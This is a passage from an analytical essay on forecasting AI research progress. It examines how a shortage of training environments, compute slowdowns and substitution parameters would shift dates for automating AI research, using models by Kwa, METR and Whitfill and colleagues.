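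There is little direct evidence from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labor and compute replace each other. They fitted two versions of the CES formula and got different estimates.

Thomas Kwa's analysis of coding at Anthropic puts a different kind of limit on *ρ*. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a CES combination of coding and other work, and assumes that coding used to take half of the time. If the two were strong complements, researchers with fast AI coders would spend most of their day on other work, and code output could not rise eightfold unless AI made coding extremely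 fast. At a *ρ* of −1, coding would have to be 23 times as fast and take only 17% of researchers' time. Kwa finds both figures too extreme, so he thinks *ρ* is higher than −1.

That would make −1 a pessimistic choice. But Kwa warns that AI tends to write longer code and that people now produce code they barely need. If useful output had risen only fourfold, a *ρ* of −1 would require coding to be 7.5 times as fast and take 27% of researchers' time, which is quite believable. His limit also concerns two parts of one person's job, where a researcher who runs out of code to write can think about the next experiment. A model in training has no obvious substitute for a missing task.

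### Growth that the trend already includes

A common mistake is to count the growth of environment building twice. Past trends already include better environments, as Redwood Research points out, so an *E* of 1 means that building continues as the trend requires, including the usual growth in spending and staff.

Suppose a forecaster sets *E* to 3 because companies are building three times as many environments as before. With *R* at 1, *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1, the wait falls from 4 years to 3.5. That half-year reduction is an error, because the observed pace already included the threefold increase. The opposite error is to assume that progress would stay on trend if building stopped growing. If the trend depended on doubling production every year and a company kept production at its current level, *E* would fall to 0.5 after a year, and progress would run at 83% of the trend.

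A forecast can also count AI's help with research twice. Kwa estimates that coding agents at Anthropic let each researcher produce roughly 2.5 times as much. He cites a rough rule of Greenblatt's in which progress rises with researchers' speed to the power 0.55. By that rule, progress is already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which matches the AI Futures Project's November figure. Many forecasts state speed-ups relative to a world without AI, and a speed-up of 10 on that scale is only 5.9 relative to today. A forecaster who enters 10 for both *R* and *E* gets a wait of 0.40 years instead of the correct 0.68.

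### Reusing environments

The formula treats environment building as a flow, like the number of experiments researchers run in a year, but companies reuse their environments. A reader of Redwood Research's essay cites a calculation by Mechanize that assumes five uses per task. If each task were used once in each of five successive training runs, only a fifth of the tasks in each run would be new, and halving production for one run would reduce that run's supply of tasks by a tenth.

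A stock of environments softens the effect of a shortage, but it also delays the benefit of faster building. Suppose that environments become obsolete at a continuous rate of 50% a year and that the company builds just enough to replace them, so its stock equals two years of production. If building stops for a year, the company still has 61% of its environments at the end, whereas the formula with *ρ* at −1 would wrongly predict that progress stops at once. If building instead becomes ten times as fast, the stock is only 2.6 times its original size after 0.4 years, the length of the shortest wait in the table. Under the formula, the company would benefit from the full factor of ten on the first day.

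Treating the stock of environments as a flow causes less error if environments become obsolete because models outgrow them rather than because time passes. When progress is ten times as fast, models outgrow their tasks ten times as fast. A company that still builds at today's pace would then be down to 22% of its stock after 0.4 years. In a fast takeoff, the supply of useful environments would therefore depend mostly on how quickly the company could make new ones, and treating the stock as a flow would be nearly right. For forecasts of the next year or two, though, this approximation exaggerates the effect of a change in building speed.

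### Hiring and moving people

An *E* of 1 also assumes that a company facing a shortage of environments does nothing about it, when in reality it can move staff to building them. In Kwa's version of the CES formula, researchers divide their time in the best way after AI speeds up part of the job, and the same method works here. With *s* at 0.2, *ρ* at −1 and an *R* of 10, a company that can reassign people freely would raise environment building from 20% of staff time to 44%. It would produce 2.2 times as many environments, while the speed-up of other work would drop from 10 to 7. The wait would fall from 1.12 years to 0.82, even if AI gave no help in building environments.

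With *ρ* at −0.155, reassigning people saves less than a week, because the shortage was causing little delay. Reassignment therefore brings the two cases closer together and makes the results for −1 look too pessimistic for any work that a company's existing staff can do.

Suppose the company also hires, and that this raises production by 70% a year on top of the growth already in the trend. With *s* at 0.2 and *ρ* at −1, the wait falls from 1.87 years to 1.60 when *R* is 3, and from 1.12 to 0.94 when *R* is 10. Hiring saves about three months in the slower case and two in the faster one, because a shorter takeoff leaves less time to recruit.

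It is doubtful that a company could keep up an extra 70% a year. Barber and Denain found that the hard parts of expansion were coordinating a growing number of task builders and maintaining good quality checks. In the discussion below Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt expects companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the compute for training in them. He reasons that companies already have an industrial process for buying more compute, but cannot spend much more on environments in a short time and still spend the money well.

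The opposite mistake is to treat all builders as interchangeable. Software engineers can switch from writing research code to building bug-repair tasks within a day, but they cannot replace a doctor who writes rubrics for diagnoses. Hiring would therefore ease a shortage of medical environments, while reassigning engineers would hardly help.

### METR's simpler model

The delays in the illustration are mostly between one month and a year. Other assumptions in the published models move dates much further.

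METR's February 2026 note offers a useful comparison because Kwa built its model to depend on as few assumptions as possible. It has eight parameters, whereas the AI Futures Model has 33. Its two equations are

$$\dot S=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}\,S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+(CS/E_{50})^{-v}}$$

*L* is human labor, *C* is compute, *S* is software efficiency and *f* is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. The term 1/(1 − *f*) comes from Amdahl's law. The fraction *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *CS*, increases, and reaches one half at *E*₅₀. The parameter *v* determines how steep the curve is.

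Kwa chose most of the values by educated guess. In the model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026, when AI can do between a quarter and half of the research. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. To get from 50% automation to 73%, effective compute has to rise between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

The model has no term for data, so training environments can enter only through the fivefold annual growth in software efficiency, a total that includes any contribution from better data. In a rough calculation with the middle values for the automation curve and constant growth, going from 37.5% automation to 99% takes 5.7 years. If a shortage of environments cut software growth to threefold a year, it would take 7.1 years. The full model gives a similar median date, 2032, because slower compute growth and greater help from AI partly cancel out.

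The milestone of automating 99% of AI research also assumes that AI does some of the environment building, if that building makes up more than 1% of the research. A user who thinks people will still do a fifth of the research, by writing tasks and verifiers, has to limit *f* to 80%. The model then never reaches its milestone, although progress continues. With the middle value for *α*, about 0.21, the fivefold increase in labor at 80% automation makes research 1.4 times as fast, compared with 2.6 times at 99%.

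In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the relative weight of labor and compute hardly changes the date, because both inputs grow quickly. The weight of environment building would likewise have no effect when *E* equals *R*, and would matter only if building fell behind. A modeler who added an environment variable and had it grow as fast as the other inputs would see no difference in the date, and might wrongly conclude that environments do not matter.

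Kwa writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows AI progress or it hits a wall. His description of a wall includes AI companies running out of useful new ways to spend resources. A severe shortage of environments could be part of such a wall, so his confidence in a date before 2036 depends on no such shortage occurring.

### From 2028 to 2049

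Kwa wrote the simpler model partly because he objects to how strongly the AI Futures Model depends on time horizons. One of the AI Futures Model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. According to METR's note, changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

By comparison, leaving environment building at today's pace in the illustration delays the forecast date by 6.4 months when *R* is 3, *s* is 0.2 and *ρ* is −1. The AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median by more than that in a single quarterly update. Adding experiment compute contributed a year to the later dates, and Lifland adds a year and a half by hand for data and unknown errors together. Even these larger adjustments are small compared with 21 years.

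But the 21 years are connected to the question of environments. Problems with the AI Futures Model's assumption about data would show up in the horizon parameter, because doublings get harder if each one requires longer and more expensive training tasks, and easier if skills carry over from short tasks. A forecaster's opinion about long training tasks can therefore move the date by many years through this parameter, but by only months in a two-input formula that takes the trend as given.

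Kwa's simpler model drops the parameter, but the uncertainty moves to *v*, which represents how readily greater ability turns into automated work. Kwa thinks researchers can measure this more directly, by studying how much AI speeds people up, and that seems right. No such study had covered environment building separately.

### A slowdown in a different input

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most detailed published estimate of what happens when an input, in this case compute, falls behind. It assumes that the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute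 growth would also halve horizon growth.

They tested one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. Horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with a slope of about 0.45. Two families are not much evidence, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models until they corrected for how efficiently developers had balanced model size against data.

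For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028. The effect is large:

| Milestone | Delay from slower compute growth |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also has diminishing returns, as the flattening may indicate, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month doubling time behind the forecast, so its dates are outdated. The pattern still applies to environments. A shortage that begins in 2028 would barely affect milestones that AI reaches in 2027, however severe it became later.

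Whitfill and colleagues' model has no separate variable for data. They estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, a figure that covers post-training and so includes the contribution of environments. Because compute is the model's only input to algorithmic progress, environments improve more slowly whenever compute growth slows. Companies might instead spend the money they would have used for chips on better training tasks, in which case the predicted delay would be too long. The model also assumes there is no software intelligence explosion, so AI that builds environments cannot speed up progress.

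An appendix to the forecast adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress, and environments can replace researchers in the same formula. Suppose that environments have a weight of 0.2 and have been growing as fast as compute. Halving their growth would then slow horizon growth by only 5%, so growth that would have taken four years would take 4.2. With a weight of 0.5, the slowdown would be 12% and the four years would become about 4.6. These effects are far smaller than those of a compute slowdown, partly because compute affects the horizon through both training and research, while environments in this version affect only research. The other reason is that the formula treats its inputs as fairly good substitutes, an assumption that anyone worried about a shortage of environments would dispute.
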